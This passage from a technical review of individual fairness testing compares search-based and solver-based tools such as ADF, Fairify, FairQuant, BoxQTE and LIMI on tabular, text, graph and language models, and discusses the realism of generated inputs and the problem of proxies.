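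On that share, EIDIG came first or joint first in 19 of 20 comparisons across Census Income, Bank Marketing, German Credit, COMPAS and a dataset on credit-card default. It came last on German Credit with label bias. In some cases, the network mattered more than the tool. On Bank Marketing, the three tools' average rank scores differed by at most 0.4 under each condition, but each tool's score changed by at least 1.2 between selection bias and label bias.

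Two features of the study limit what it shows about the published tools. Du and Chen guided each generator with measures of neuron activity, so Aequitas was no longer a black-box tool. The budget of 1,000 inputs is also very small, since the usual setup runs that many steps on a single seed.

### Counts, speed and queries

In the MAFT tests, Aequitas found discriminatory instances faster, but MAFT found more of them. Suppose Aequitas finds 1,000 instances at 100 per second, which takes 10 seconds. At the average ratios that Wang and colleagues report, MAFT would find about 14,700 at 72 per second, which takes about 205 seconds. MAFT's total is larger because it runs about 20 times as long. Aequitas would probably slow down if it ran for 205 seconds, because its searches return fewer new instances over time. Wang and colleagues also describe Aequitas's speed as very unstable.

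The ranking changes when tools are compared by the time they take to find a first instance. In the DICE tests, Aequitas took 0.03 seconds on average and DICE took 1.46 seconds. DICE was the fastest of the four tools to reach 1,000 instances, taking 57 seconds on average. Aequitas would therefore suit a tester who only wants to show that a network discriminates, but DICE would be better for collecting thousands of examples.

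None of the comparisons in the first table limits model queries, which may be an outside auditor's scarcest resource. On Census Income with gender protected, MAFT may need 7,200 queries per seed in the local phase, compared with 2,000 for Aequitas, so it would have to succeed 3.6 times as often to find as many instances per query. Monjezi and colleagues measured average local success rates of 20.6% for Aequitas and 33.0% for ADF, a ratio of 1.6. If MAFT's rate is close to ADF's, Aequitas would find more than twice as many instances per query in the local phase. The gap would be smaller for age, where the flip check takes more queries.

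Counting pairs instead of inputs can also change how large an improvement appears. On Census Income with gender protected and the five-layer network, Du and Chen counted an average of 2,615 pairs without CausalFT and about 4,141 valid pairs with it, a rise of 58%. The share of distinct inputs that were discriminatory rose by only one percentage point. CausalFT therefore seems to match the same inputs with more partners rather than find many new discriminatory inputs.

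Some researchers judge how thorough a set of tests is by its *neuron coverage*, the share of the network's neurons that the tests activate. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen compared five measures of thoroughness with the share of discriminatory inputs. Neuron coverage and two measures of how unusual the tests are for the network generally rose with that share. The other two, which track neurons driven outside their normal range, tended to be misleading. When only the hyperparameters varied, most of the correlations were weak. High coverage is therefore an unreliable sign that a tool has found more discrimination.

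### What a large count is worth

The main reason to generate many discriminatory instances is to retrain the network on them, so Wang and colleagues define the task as generating as many diverse instances as possible to help reduce the network's discrimination. A large count can also show that the problem extends across the input domain, if the instances come from many seeds.

The number of discriminatory inputs can also grow without any new fault. For example, adding a phone digit that the toy model ignores would turn its 19 discriminatory combinations of income and savings into 190 distinct ones. The fault would be the same, and so would the density, since the domain would also be ten times as large.

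Local search also produces this kind of repetition on real networks, as in ADF's census example. A tool that finds 10,000 instances from 20 seeds would score higher on the usual measure than one that finds 2,000 from 400 seeds, though the second has probably covered more of the domain. Reporting the number of seeds that led to discriminatory instances would help, but the main figures in the first table don't include it.

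I&D groups instances by the explanations of their predictions. A comparison could also measure variety by counting the groups that each tool reaches, so that a thousand near-copies would usually count once. The count would depend on the explanation method and on how finely it divides the instances.

The severity score in DICE, by Monjezi and colleagues, gives a developer a much shorter list to start from, but the few worst inputs may all come from the same seed and show the same fault. A developer who fixes only those could miss a milder fault that affects many more people, and the score does not measure how many real applicants resemble each input.

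## Solvers and exact counts as a check on search

In experiments on tree models, Zhao and colleagues gave four search tools an hour for each of ten tasks. On three tasks, no tool found a discriminatory instance because none existed. On a fourth, AFT and SG also found none, although about 0.09% of the domain was discriminatory. In *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022) call testing under-approximated because it can expose unfair treatment but cannot prove that there is none.

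A solver can supply such a proof because it analyzes whole sets of inputs at once. SG also calls a solver, but on a surrogate tree, so the results prove nothing about the model. The tools below encode the model itself.

### Two copies of one model

The tester writes constraints for two copies of the model with identical weights. The copies must receive the same non-protected values but different protected values, and they must output different labels. The solver can return values that satisfy every constraint, which form a discriminatory pair. It can also prove that no such values exist, or run out of time without determining whether they do.

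The toy model approves an applicant when a + b + 2g is at least 10, where g is the group. A discriminatory pair needs a + b < 10, so that the model rejects group 0, and a + b + 2 ≥ 10, so that it approves group 1. The values a = 4 and b = 4 satisfy both. If the model gave group no weight, the constraints would be a + b < 10 and a + b ≥ 10. These contradict each other, which proves, without running the model on any applicant, that no discriminatory pair exists.

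### One ReLU unit, and why the cost grows

A neural network is harder because of its activation functions. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise, which no single linear equation can express. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, encode each unit with two extra variables, s and z:

- weighted sum = x − s
- x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- z is 0 or 1
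- if z = 1, then x ≤ 0
- if z = 0, then s ≤ 0

Here x is the unit's output and s is the size of the negative part that ReLU discards. Suppose the weighted sum is −3. Without z, the solver could choose x = 5 and s = 8, although the correct output is 0. With z = 1, x must be 0 and s must be 3. With z = 0, s would be 0 and x would be −3, which the second line forbids. Problems that mix linear constraints with whole-number variables like z are called *mixed-integer programs*.

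Each z doubles the number of cases. A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive units, and two copies have up to 2²ⁿ. With 24 hidden units, two copies have up to 2.8 × 10¹⁴ patterns, and with 300 they have up to about 10¹⁸⁰. Most of these patterns cannot occur for any input, and solvers often rule out many at once, but the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network.

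### Fairify: smaller regions, smaller networks

*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reduces the number of cases by splitting the domain into small regions. Within each region, many units never become active, so they can be removed without changing the network's output there.

Suppose a unit computes a − b − 3, where income a and savings b each run from 0 to 9. Its weighted sum ranges from −12 to 6, so the solver must handle both the case where the unit is active and the case where it is inactive. In the region where a is at most 4 and b is at least 5, the sum never exceeds −4, so the unit is always inactive and Fairify can delete it. Fairify finds these limits by *interval arithmetic*, which combines the highest and lowest possible values of a unit's inputs. It then uses small solver queries to look for more inactive units.

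Fairify splits every attribute with a wide range into pieces and takes all combinations, which gave 510 regions for Bank Marketing, 201 for German Credit and 16,000 for Census Income. If the solver can't settle a region in 100 seconds, Fairify runs the network on 1,000 random inputs, prunes further by removing units that never fired and look unimportant, and tries again. A proof found after this extra pruning holds only for the pruned network, so Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying that version instead of the original.

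The Fairify evaluation used 25 small networks from Kaggle and earlier papers. The plain solver settled one of them in 30 hours. Fairify settled 19 within 30 minutes each, and three more when given an hour and smaller regions.

In all 22 settled cases, Fairify found a discriminatory pair. One pair is enough to show that a network discriminates, but proving fairness requires every region to pass, which did not happen for any network. On the 12 Census networks, the 30-minute runs resolved less than 5% of the regions. Fairify resolved every region for only three of the 25 networks. One was a German Credit network with ten hidden units, where 199 of the 201 regions passed and two contained a discriminatory pair. That result helps a developer by confining the problem to two known parts of the domain.

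### From counterexamples to shares of the domain

The share of regions that contain a pair is a poor measure of the density of pairs. For another German Credit network, *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) reports that Fairify found pairs in 194 of the 201 regions. That is 97% of the regions, but only 194 known counterexamples among more than 435 trillion inputs.

FairQuant directly measures the shares of fair and discriminatory inputs. For each region, it computes lower and upper limits on the network's output for each protected group. Every input in the region is fair if both ranges lie on the same side of the decision threshold, and discriminatory if they lie on opposite sides. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the region along the most influential attribute and repeats the calculation.

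Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a hiring network that has two hidden units. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, gender, and experience from 0 to 5 years, which makes 30 pairs of applicants. FairQuant cannot reach a verdict on the whole domain at once, so it splits the domain. For scores of 4 and 5, the output is at least 1.49 for women and 1.0 for men, both above the threshold of 0, so FairQuant certifies these 12 pairs (40%) as fair. A further split certifies the six pairs with a score of 3. Checking the remaining 12 pairs by hand shows that six are discriminatory, all favouring the woman, so the density of discriminatory pairs is 20%.

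FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested, including the 25 from Fairify, and never took more than about eight minutes. All 25 discriminated on the attribute tested, so none could be certified as fair.

FairQuant measured density more precisely on some datasets than on others. On seven networks trained on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, it decided the whole domain and found between 1.76% and 2.72% of it discriminatory. The largest network had 10,000 hidden units and took 101 seconds. But all seven percentages are whole multiples of 0.16%, or 1/625, and each multiple equals the number of counterexamples found. This suggests that the domain had only about 625 combinations of attributes other than race, few enough to check with a simple loop.

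On the other 25 networks, the share proved discriminatory was 0%, because FairQuant stops splitting a small region once it finds a counterexample there and leaves the whole region undecided. The undecided share is therefore an upper limit on density. For the Census networks this limit ranged from 9% to 81%, too loose to check a sampling estimate. Some other networks had much tighter limits, such as 0.19% for age on a German Credit network that Biswas and Rajan attribute to Zhang and colleagues.

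Zhang and colleagues had estimated a density of 27.9% for age on German Credit. The benchmark encodes age with only two values, and its network may have different weights. A solver's limit applies only to the exact network and encoding the tester gave it.

### Following one input's path

*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* uses PyCT, a tool for concolic testing, which combines concrete values with symbols. PyCT runs the network on one record and treats the protected attribute as both a value and an unknown. It applies dynamic symbolic execution, the method that SG adapted, to the network itself. Each condition describes whether a ReLU unit is active, and the solver looks for a protected value that changes one of these conditions. In the paper's small example, the network gives the record [0, 5] label 0. The solver returns 6 for the protected first attribute,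 and the network gives [6, 5] label 1.

PyCT found a discriminatory instance in 23 of the 25 Fairify networks, with up to 1,500 records each, while Fairify's 30-minute runs found one in 19. PyCT took far longer on some networks, up to 36,028 seconds for one on which it succeeded.

The solver contributed little to this success, however. PyCT changes only the protected attribute of a fixed record, so when that attribute has few values, the flip check tests for the same thing. On the German Credit network with ten hidden units, checking 1,500 records for sex takes 3,000 model runs. PyCT made 15,000 solver queries over a recorded 52,218 seconds and found nothing. Fairify had found discriminatory pairs in two regions of that network, so PyCT missed discrimination that was there, as any search can. On 11 of the 25 networks, PyCT needed no more than 11 test inputs, which suggests that flip checks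 on a handful of records would have found discrimination in those networks too.

A later version of the tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network and lets the solver change the shared attributes as well, so it can test people who are not in the data. With two or three protected attributes at once, it found discriminatory pairs in 15 of 17 networks.

PyFair can also prove fairness if it exhausts every path. To test this, the researchers took five German Credit networks and set every weight from the age input to zero, so that age could not affect the result. PyFair proved the networks with nine and ten hidden units fair within 1,800 seconds. It timed out on the other three, which had 50 to 124 units, although they were also fair by construction.

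### Certificates and the number of outcomes

Akash and colleagues use their mixed-integer program to maximise the difference between the scores of the two copies. They call the network fair if the largest possible difference is at most 0.05. This definition differs from the flip check, which looks for a change of label. Scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are within the 0.05 limit although the label changes, and scores of 0.60 and 0.70 exceed it although the label stays the same.

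HyFair found more violations than Fairify on 17 of 20 Census and Bank Marketing networks. On one Census network, HyFair averaged 23.2 violations and Fairify averaged 1.4. HyFair then starts a search from each violation, comparing inputs by how many distinct outcomes one person can get, a measure from DICE. It groups scores into buckets 0.05 wide, so the maximum is 20. The search uses *simulated annealing*, which usually moves to better inputs but sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. When progress stops, HyFair gets a new starting point from the solver.

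On six of the 12 Census networks, four hours of search found a person whose score could fall in any of the 20 buckets, depending only on protected attributes. On the Bank Marketing networks, the maximum was between six and nine buckets. Such extreme cases can be rare. On one Census network, the search found 2,245 violations on average, and fewer than four of them reached that network's maximum of 19 buckets. Simulated annealing added little to the maximum itself, since an unguided random walk from the solver's starting points reached the same maximum on 11 of 18 networks.

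The other two networks, both for Bank Marketing, were left out because Akash and colleagues count them as certified fair. But Fairify found violations on both in the same experiment, with an average of 0.6 on one and 8.4 on the other, and Kim and colleagues report 5,135 and 7,017 counterexamples on the same two networks. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the choice of seed. A solver that stops at a time limit has not proved anything, so the certification of these two networks means only that the search found no violations.

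### The exact region of a tree ensemble

Ensembles of decision trees are easier to analyse completely because their output is constant over large blocks of the domain. An input follows one path through each tree, and all inputs that follow the same combination of paths get the same label. These inputs form a *box*, with a range for every attribute.

AFT searches a surrogate tree for two paths that lead to different labels and overlap, meaning that they require different protected values but allow the same non-protected ones. Some of its candidates are false because the surrogate only approximates the model. Here the trees are the model itself, so every input in such an overlap is discriminatory and needs no flip check.

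BoxQTE, the tool of Zhao and colleagues, uses a solver to find every pair of boxes that have different labels and overlap in this way. Adding up the overlaps, without counting any input twice, gives the exact density. If the tester stops early, BoxQTE still gives lower and upper limits on the density. In one test, it finished all 25 problems, in 131 seconds on average. A version of FairQuant's approach adapted to trees, which repeatedly splits regions, finished between five and nine of the 25 problems within ten minutes each, depending on how it chose the splits.

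Calzavara and colleagues had earlier used boxes to describe where a tree ensemble is fair. Their method returns readable conditions, for example that gender never affects the decision for customers who earn more than a given salary. It finds simple conditions first, and if the tester stops it early, the conditions already found remain valid.

Both approaches depend on the size of the ensemble. Zhao and colleagues used 50 trees of depth 3 and report that the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the number of trees.

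### BoxQTE against four search tools

Once BoxQTE has the region, it can draw as many discriminatory instances from it as needed. Zhao and colleagues took a million random draws for each task and compared the number of distinct instances with the number four black-box tools found in an hour. The table omits the three tasks without any discriminatory instances.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Exact density | BoxQTE | AFT | ExpGA | THEMIS | SG |
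|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| COMPAS, age | 2.85% | 31,658 | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| German Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| German Credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
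| Law school, age | 0.09% | 999,999 | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |

(Another of their tables gives race instead of age for COMPAS and the law school data.)

On average, BoxQTE found 12.2 times as many instances as AFT, 63 times as many as ExpGA, 654 times as many as THEMIS and 1,714 times as many as SG. It took 50 seconds on average, compared with an hour for the others. The time saving is real, but the ratios depend on the choice to draw a million samples, and would have been nearly ten times as large with ten million. BoxQTE also has access to the trees, whereas the other four tools use only the model's outputs.

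THEMIS found 2.6 times as many instances as SG on average and beat it on five of the seven tasks. Agarwal and colleagues reported the reverse, but they limited the number of inputs instead of the time, so SG's slowness did not count against it. They also tested logistic regression, whereas this comparison used tree ensembles. Neither result shows which tool does better on a neural network.

THEMIS was slow here too. Dividing its counts by the exact densities implies roughly 7 to 32 random draws a second, compared with about 470 for Udeshi and colleagues' random generator on a small neural network. A faster sampler would have put THEMIS further ahead of SG.

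### Measuring what a search misses

A tester who has the exact discriminatory region can calculate what share of its instances a search missed. On COMPAS, these regions hold only thousands or tens of thousands of inputs, so a million draws will almost certainly hit every one, and BoxQTE's counts of 31,658 and 8,118 should be complete. For gender, THEMIS had found 21% of the instances after an hour, ExpGA 4% and SG 1%.

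AFT appears to have found about half the discriminatory inputs on each of the two COMPAS tasks, but the shortfall may come from how they were counted. AFT's public code counts pairs, each of which contains two discriminatory inputs. If Zhao and colleagues kept that count, AFT found up to 93% of the discriminatory inputs for gender, and possibly nearly all of them on the other task.

On larger domains, every tool finds only a tiny fraction of the discriminatory inputs. For age on German Credit, BoxQTE's million draws gave 999,987 distinct instances, so presumably 13 were repeats. So few repeats implies a discriminatory region of roughly 40 billion inputs. ExpGA found the most of the four search tools, with 1,930 instances, or about one in 20 million of that estimated total. Collecting more instances would barely change that share.

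A better measure for such domains would be the share of the region's volume that lies in boxes where a search has found at least one instance. A thousand near-copies of one person would mostly count once, and a box that no search had reached would show up as missed. BoxQTE already computes the boxes this needs for tree ensembles. For neural networks of ordinary size, the nearest equivalent is FairQuant's undecided regions, which cover up to four fifths of the domain on the Census networks.

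## Whether the inputs found could occur in practice

A discriminatory instance can lie anywhere in the input domain, which includes combinations of attribute values that no real person could have. Exact counts have the same problem because BoxQTE's densities cover every combination of values the tester allows. A developer who receives ten thousand discriminatory instances therefore can't tell from that number how many will occur in practice.

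### A woman listed as a husband

The usual tools produce inputs describing people who could not exist, for two reasons. The search changes the non-protected attributes independently of each other, and the flip check changes the protected attribute without changing the attributes correlated with it. Zhang and colleagues see little harm in the independent changes because they consider the attributes of most tabular data "relatively independent from each other".

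In the Census Income dataset, the relationship column has six values, including "husband" and "wife", so two of the 12 combinations of sex and relationship are contradictory. Marital status adds more contradictions, such as a wife who has never married. At least 22 of the 84 combinations of these three columns could not describe anyone under the 1994 census's definitions, and a uniform random draw produces one of them about a quarter of the time.

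ADF clips each attribute to its valid range separately, so any combination of valid values passes, even an unrealistic one. It would correct a working week of 200 hours, but it would not change an input with the sex "female" and the relationship "husband", because both values are valid.

Even a search that started from real people and never moved away from them would have problems at the flip check. In a 2024 follow-up to the *FairLay-ML* thesis, Yu and three co-authors give the example of a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner.

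| Version of the person | Sex | Relationship | Predicted income above $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Male | Husband | yes |
| After the flip check | Female | Husband | no |
| After adjusting the relationship as well | Female | Wife | yes |

The flip check reports discrimination, but the label changes only for a combination of attributes that is rare in the training data. A woman with a realistic combination gets the same label as the man.

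To see how often this happens, Yu and colleagues took 100 random tests on Census Income with sex protected and adjusted the related attributes by hand. They report a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%. These rates fit only one split of the tests, in which 51 showed discrimination after adjustment, 14 of them missed by the flip check, and 49 did not, 10 of them wrongly flagged. About a fifth of the flip check's 47 reports were therefore false, and it missed more than a quarter of the real cases. The sample is small and the people who built the tool made the judgements, but the flip check clearly made both kinds of error.

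Adjusting inputs by hand is also difficult because people disagree about what to adjust. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to turn a man into a comparable woman by changing up to seven attributes until the model's decision changed, and nine succeeded. In all 12 ratings of the results, classmates called the new person valid, but in half they said she was too different from the original, for example because her education had changed. Some students thought a separated person could still count as a husband or wife.

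### The case for testing people who are not customers

Galhotra and colleagues chose the full domain because, they argue, restricting tests to real-world inputs can hide discrimination. Suppose every current customer of the bank in the toy model has income and savings that add up to at least 10. The model approves all of them whatever their group, so a test on customers finds no discrimination. If the bank then starts to lend to poorer people, applicants with a sum of 8 or 9 will get different answers depending on their group. A test on the full domain would have found this defect before the bank expanded its lending.

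A score on a chosen population measures apparent discrimination, which depends on who uses the system as well as on the model. A bank needs this score to predict how many of its present customers the defect affects. A score on the full domain measures something different, and the argument for using it covers only people who could one day apply. A female husband will not apply, so a finding about her is at most a hint that the model has learned to use sex.

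Impossible inputs might make a model look worse than it is. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the same networks to measure the share of discriminatory instances among random inputs and among the rows of the dataset.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Random inputs | Rows of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Census Income, race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Census Income, age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
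| Bank Marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| German Credit, age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| German Credit, gender | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| US medical spending, gender | 7.8% | 11.7% |

In all six cases the real rows were discriminatory at least as often as the random inputs, and on Census Income more than twice as often. A THEMIS score for these census networks would therefore have understated how many real people the flip check flags. Xiao and colleagues argue that a trained model's decision boundary runs close to most of the real data, which would explain the pattern. Each real person's counterpart still differs only in the protected attribute, so the figures for real rows include some implausible people, such as a 20-year-old widow with the career of a 60-year-old.

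### LIMI: searching among plausible people

LIMI, a tool built by Xiao and colleagues, is designed to keep the search among realistic rows. It uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a *latent vector*, into a synthetic row, while a discriminator learns to distinguish synthetic rows from real ones. After training, most latent vectors give rows that resemble the data. LIMI changes the latent vector instead of changing the attributes directly, so related attributes can change together.

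The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a million latent vectors, turn each into a row, and record the tested model's label and confidence.
2. Keep the rows with a confidence above 0.7, balance the two labels, and fit a flat boundary between them in the latent space.
3. Move each latent vector onto that boundary by the shortest route.
4. Add two more points, one at a distance of 0.3 on each side, because the boundary is only approximate.
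5. Turn the three points into rows and run the flip check on each until one is discriminatory.

Step 3 is a single calculation. If the boundary is w·z + b = 0 and w has length 1, the new point is z − (w·z + b)w. With w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −1 and z = (3, 4), the distance to the boundary is 1.8 + 3.2 − 1 = 4, so the new point is (3 − 2.4, 4 − 3.2) = (0.6, 0.8). The two extra points are (0.78, 1.04) and (0.42, 0.56).

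LIMI has no local phase. It generates each instance from a separate random starting point, so its results do not cluster around a few seeds as ADF's do. However, the tester needs the training data to build the GAN, and the model must return confidence scores. Building the GAN took 13 minutes on average.

Xiao and colleagues compared LIMI with six earlier tools on six-layer networks, with a one-hour limit. They measured realism by average tabular naturalness (ATN). The table gives averages over seven tasks.

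| Tool | Discriminatory instances found | ATN |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 2,451 | 58.3% |
| SG | 8,121 | 48.6% |
| ADF | 7,987 | 69.1% |
| EIDIG | 8,222 | 69.0% |
| NeuronFair | 8,301 | 69.4% |
| ExpGA | 49,981 | 55.3% |
| LIMI | 149,711 | 81.3% |

LIMI also led on random forests, though only by a factor of about two over SG and ExpGA. The counts on networks may not be a fair comparison, because LIMI had a million starting points and each rival had 1,000. The gradient-based tools may also have run slowly on this setup, since ADF found only about three instances a second for gender on Census Income, compared with eight a second in the 500-second test by Zhang and colleagues.

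ATN averages two scores. One compares the distribution of each column in the generated rows with the same column in the dataset, and the other compares the relationships between each pair of columns. Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfect match. LIMI scored between 80% and 83% on every task, and the methods it was compared with scored between 41% and 74%.

This is good evidence that LIMI's rows resemble the data as a group, but weak evidence about single rows. Suppose a tool copied Census Income perfectly and then changed the sex from male to female in a tenth of the rows, all of them husbands. Of the 13 columns and 78 pairs of columns, the sex column and the 12 pairs that include it would each score 10 points lower. ATN would fall from 100% to about 98.8%, even though a tenth of the rows would describe no real person.

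A score of 100% would not be the right target, because the people a model discriminates against need not resemble the average person in the data. A tool that returned only real victims could therefore score lower. Xiao and colleagues checked the ranking with two other statistical methods, a classifier for spotting generated rows and the distance to the nearest real row, and both supported it. They did not ask people to judge whether the rows were believable.

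LIMI also leaves the flip check unchanged. The man it generates may be realistic, but the check compares him with a woman who differs from him only in sex, and she may not be. Xiao and colleagues justify this by reporting that the protected attributes are not significantly correlated with any others, with an average correlation of 0.09 on Census Income. An average over a dozen columns can easily be low even when one of them is strongly linked to a protected attribute, as relationship is to sex. They also used Spearman's rank correlation, which treats the arbitrary codes of categories like "husband" as an ordered scale.

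Xiao and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs. They fitted a second flat boundary in the latent space, between male and female faces, and reflected each latent vector across it to change the gender. In an hour, a smile detector changed its answer for about 5,000 of 50,000 faces. But if the reflection also altered the mouth slightly, the detector may have been right to change its answer.

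### Changing the related attributes too

Recent work has examined how tests flip the protected attribute. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists unrealistic tests and false positives from changed protected attributes among the open challenges. Dahal and Kacker (2026), in *TabChange*, point out that even tools designed to produce natural instances flip the protected attribute without adjusting the other attributes. Their method first checks whether leaving the others unchanged matters.

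TabChange computes the *mutual information* between the protected attribute and every other attribute. Mutual information is zero when two attributes are independent and rises as the link between them gets stronger. If no value exceeds 0.1, TabChange flips only the protected attribute. On Census Income, sex scores 0.27 with relationship and 0.12 with marital status, so flipping sex alone is not enough. Race scores at most 0.10, with country of origin, so TabChange just flips it. In the COMPAS reoffending data, none of the values that Dahal and Kacker list for sex, race or age exceeds 0.05.

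Above the threshold, TabChange trains three networks together. An encoder compresses each row into a code, a discriminator predicts the person's sex from the code, and a decoder rebuilds the row from the code and the sex the tester requests. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator's predictions fail, which removes information about the original sex from the code. The decoder must then rely on the requested sex and fit the other attributes to it.

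Dahal and Kacker judged realism by mining rules from each dataset and checking whether the edited rows obeyed them. On Census Income, 99.8% of the rows edited to change sex obeyed the rules. These rows were on average 2.75 units away from the originals, compared with 1.41 when only sex was changed. In this encoding a changed category adds 2 to the squared distance, so 2.75 corresponds to roughly four changed categories, sex and three others. This is a problem for a fairness test, because the more attributes change, the harder it is to attribute a change of label to sex.

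The threshold also failed on German Credit. Sex and age have weak links to the other attributes there (0.04), so TabChange flipped them directly, but only 45% and 43% of the flipped rows obeyed the rules. A competing method that adjusts the other attributes reached 85% and 79%. Either several weak links add up to a strong one, or the rules are partly coincidence because German Credit has only 1,000 rows. Dahal and Kacker did not run a classifier on the edited rows, so their results do not show how many reported instances would still be discriminatory after the adjustment. Yu's 100 tests remain a rough guide to that number.

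CausalFT, by Du and Chen, uses its causal graph only to guide the search, and the two inputs in a discriminatory pair still differ only in the protected attribute. *Fairness Invariants* updates dependent attributes, but for rule-based programs, where a person can specify the dependencies. For neural networks it also uses THEMIS, which does not update dependent attributes.

### Text: synonyms that are not synonyms

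All of these methods require attributes whose values one can step through or look up, and a sentence has none. Zhang and colleagues adapted ADF to text by treating each word as an attribute and replacing it with one of its ten nearest neighbours in a *word embedding*, a table that gives every word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. This version found 2.68 times as many discriminatory instances as random replacement and changed an average of only 3.13 words per comment, in comments of about 80 words.

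Zhang and colleagues measured whether the new comments stayed close to the originals. They counted shared words and phrases, and used a language model to compare the meaning of the two versions. ADF did better than random replacement on all five measures. As with LIMI, the measures involve no human readers.

Their own worked example shows what such measures miss. The original is a Wikipedia discussion comment that criticises a list of slurs about Jews and African Americans as the invention of a racist. The task is to decide whether the comment is toxic, and the protected attribute is ethnicity. Changing "African" to "Latino" does not change the label, so ADF looks for another word to replace. It selects "Jews", which has the greatest effect on the output, and replaces it with "Gypsies", chosen from ten neighbours that also include "Jewish", "Christians", "Nazis", "Catholics", "Muslims", "Arabs",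 "Jew", "Germans" and "Orthodox". The comment then becomes a discriminatory instance.

None of the other groups on that list is a synonym for Jews. The embedding places them near "Jews" because people write about them in similar sentences. With "Gypsies" in place of "Jews", the comment makes a claim about a different people, using a name that many Roma consider offensive, and a toxicity classifier might reasonably respond to that. ADF also counted "Jews" as a non-protected word, although ethnicity and religion are both protected attributes in the study. The flip check is still sound, since both comments in the pair contain "Gypsies" and differ only in "African" and "Latino". But the search reached this pair by swapping one ethnic group for another, which is the kind of change it was supposed to avoid. The swap would barely affect an overlap measure, because 40 of the 41 words are the same.

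Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "black" and "white" in their word lists may refer to colours, and that no list covers every word that indicates gender, such as "actress".

### Graphs

A *graph neural network* makes predictions about connected things, such as people in a social network, and bases each person's prediction on their own data and their neighbours'. Nasiri (2025), in *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks*, explains that existing tools do not work for these models because the tools treat every row as independent. In a graph, changing one person's data can alter the predictions for everyone connected to them.

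The flip check is therefore incomplete. Changing an applicant's gender might change a friend's label but not the applicant's own. A lender's network could also reject applicants because most of their contacts are women, and flipping an applicant's own gender would never reveal this.

Nasiri reviewed 136 papers on individual fairness and found none dedicated to fairness testing for graph neural networks. In a doctoral plan without results, Nasiri proposes adapting gradient search and GANs so that each changed person keeps the same number of connections and a similar mix of neighbours. Suitable test data are also hard to find. Researchers often turn German Credit into a graph by linking clients with similar accounts, but these links add little information to the original table.

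### What carries over to language models

Language models return free text, so there is no label to compare. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe a founder who wants help with an email proposing how to split a new company's shares among three people. They found that Grok 4 proposed 40% for the sender if the sender was male and an equal 33% each if she was female. The inputs are paired as in a flip check, but a person or a program has to decide whether the answers differ in a way that matters.

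Staab and colleagues give that job to a second language model. For each version of a question they collect three answers, to reduce the effect of chance, and the judge scores all of them together for bias on a scale from 1 to 5. It also scores how relevant the attribute is to the question, how openly the answers acknowledge the bias, and whether the model refused to answer for one group. These combine into one fitness value:

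fitness = bias × (6 − relevance)/5 × (6 − acknowledgement)/5 × (1 − 0.5 × refusal)

A bias score of 4 is unchanged if sex has nothing to do with the question, the answers do not mention bias and the model never refuses. If the question is about a medical condition that differs between the sexes and relevance is 5, the score drops to 0.8. In a study with 47 participants, the judge's scores correlated well with human scores.

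Their search most resembles the older tools. It begins with a few handwritten seed questions, which need not be discriminatory, and only one of the seeds for race scored highly. In each round, the method uses part of its budget on topics that have worked before and part on new ones, and a language model rewrites the questions. Like the two-phase scheme, it combines seeds, broad exploration and intensive search near past successes. It has no unit step, and it can't guarantee that every reported instance meets the definition, because a judge can be wrong and a model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

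Other tests of language models keep only the pairs. In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) generate prompts that differ only in a protected attribute and measure how similar the answers are in meaning. A pair passes if the similarity reaches a threshold the tester sets in advance. They report up to 60% better detection than METAL, an earlier tool based on pairs. A similarity threshold could still miss the shares example, because two emails that differ mainly in a percentage have nearly the same meaning.

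*GenFair* (2025) also generates its starting prompts systematically, to expose bias about gender, ethnicity and socioeconomic status. When the number of queries is limited, *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* (2025) chooses which kinds of change to test first, based on how varied the resulting sentences are. This does part of the job of search, since it determines which queries to run.

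### Proxies

A model that never receives the protected attribute passes every flip check, because two people who differ only in that attribute give it the same input. Chen and colleagues list the idea that such a model is fair as *fairness through unawareness*. They say its weakness is that other attributes may correlate with the missing one.

Suppose the toy model receives a postcode, north or south, instead of the applicant's group. It approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least 10 in the north and at least 8 in the south. If 90% of group 0 live in the north, 90% of group 1 live in the south, and income and savings have the same distribution everywhere, the model approves 46.9% of group 0 and 62.1% of group 1. The gap is 15.2 points, compared with 19 when the model used group directly. Every search tool would report zero discriminatory instances for group, and a solver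 would prove the model fair.

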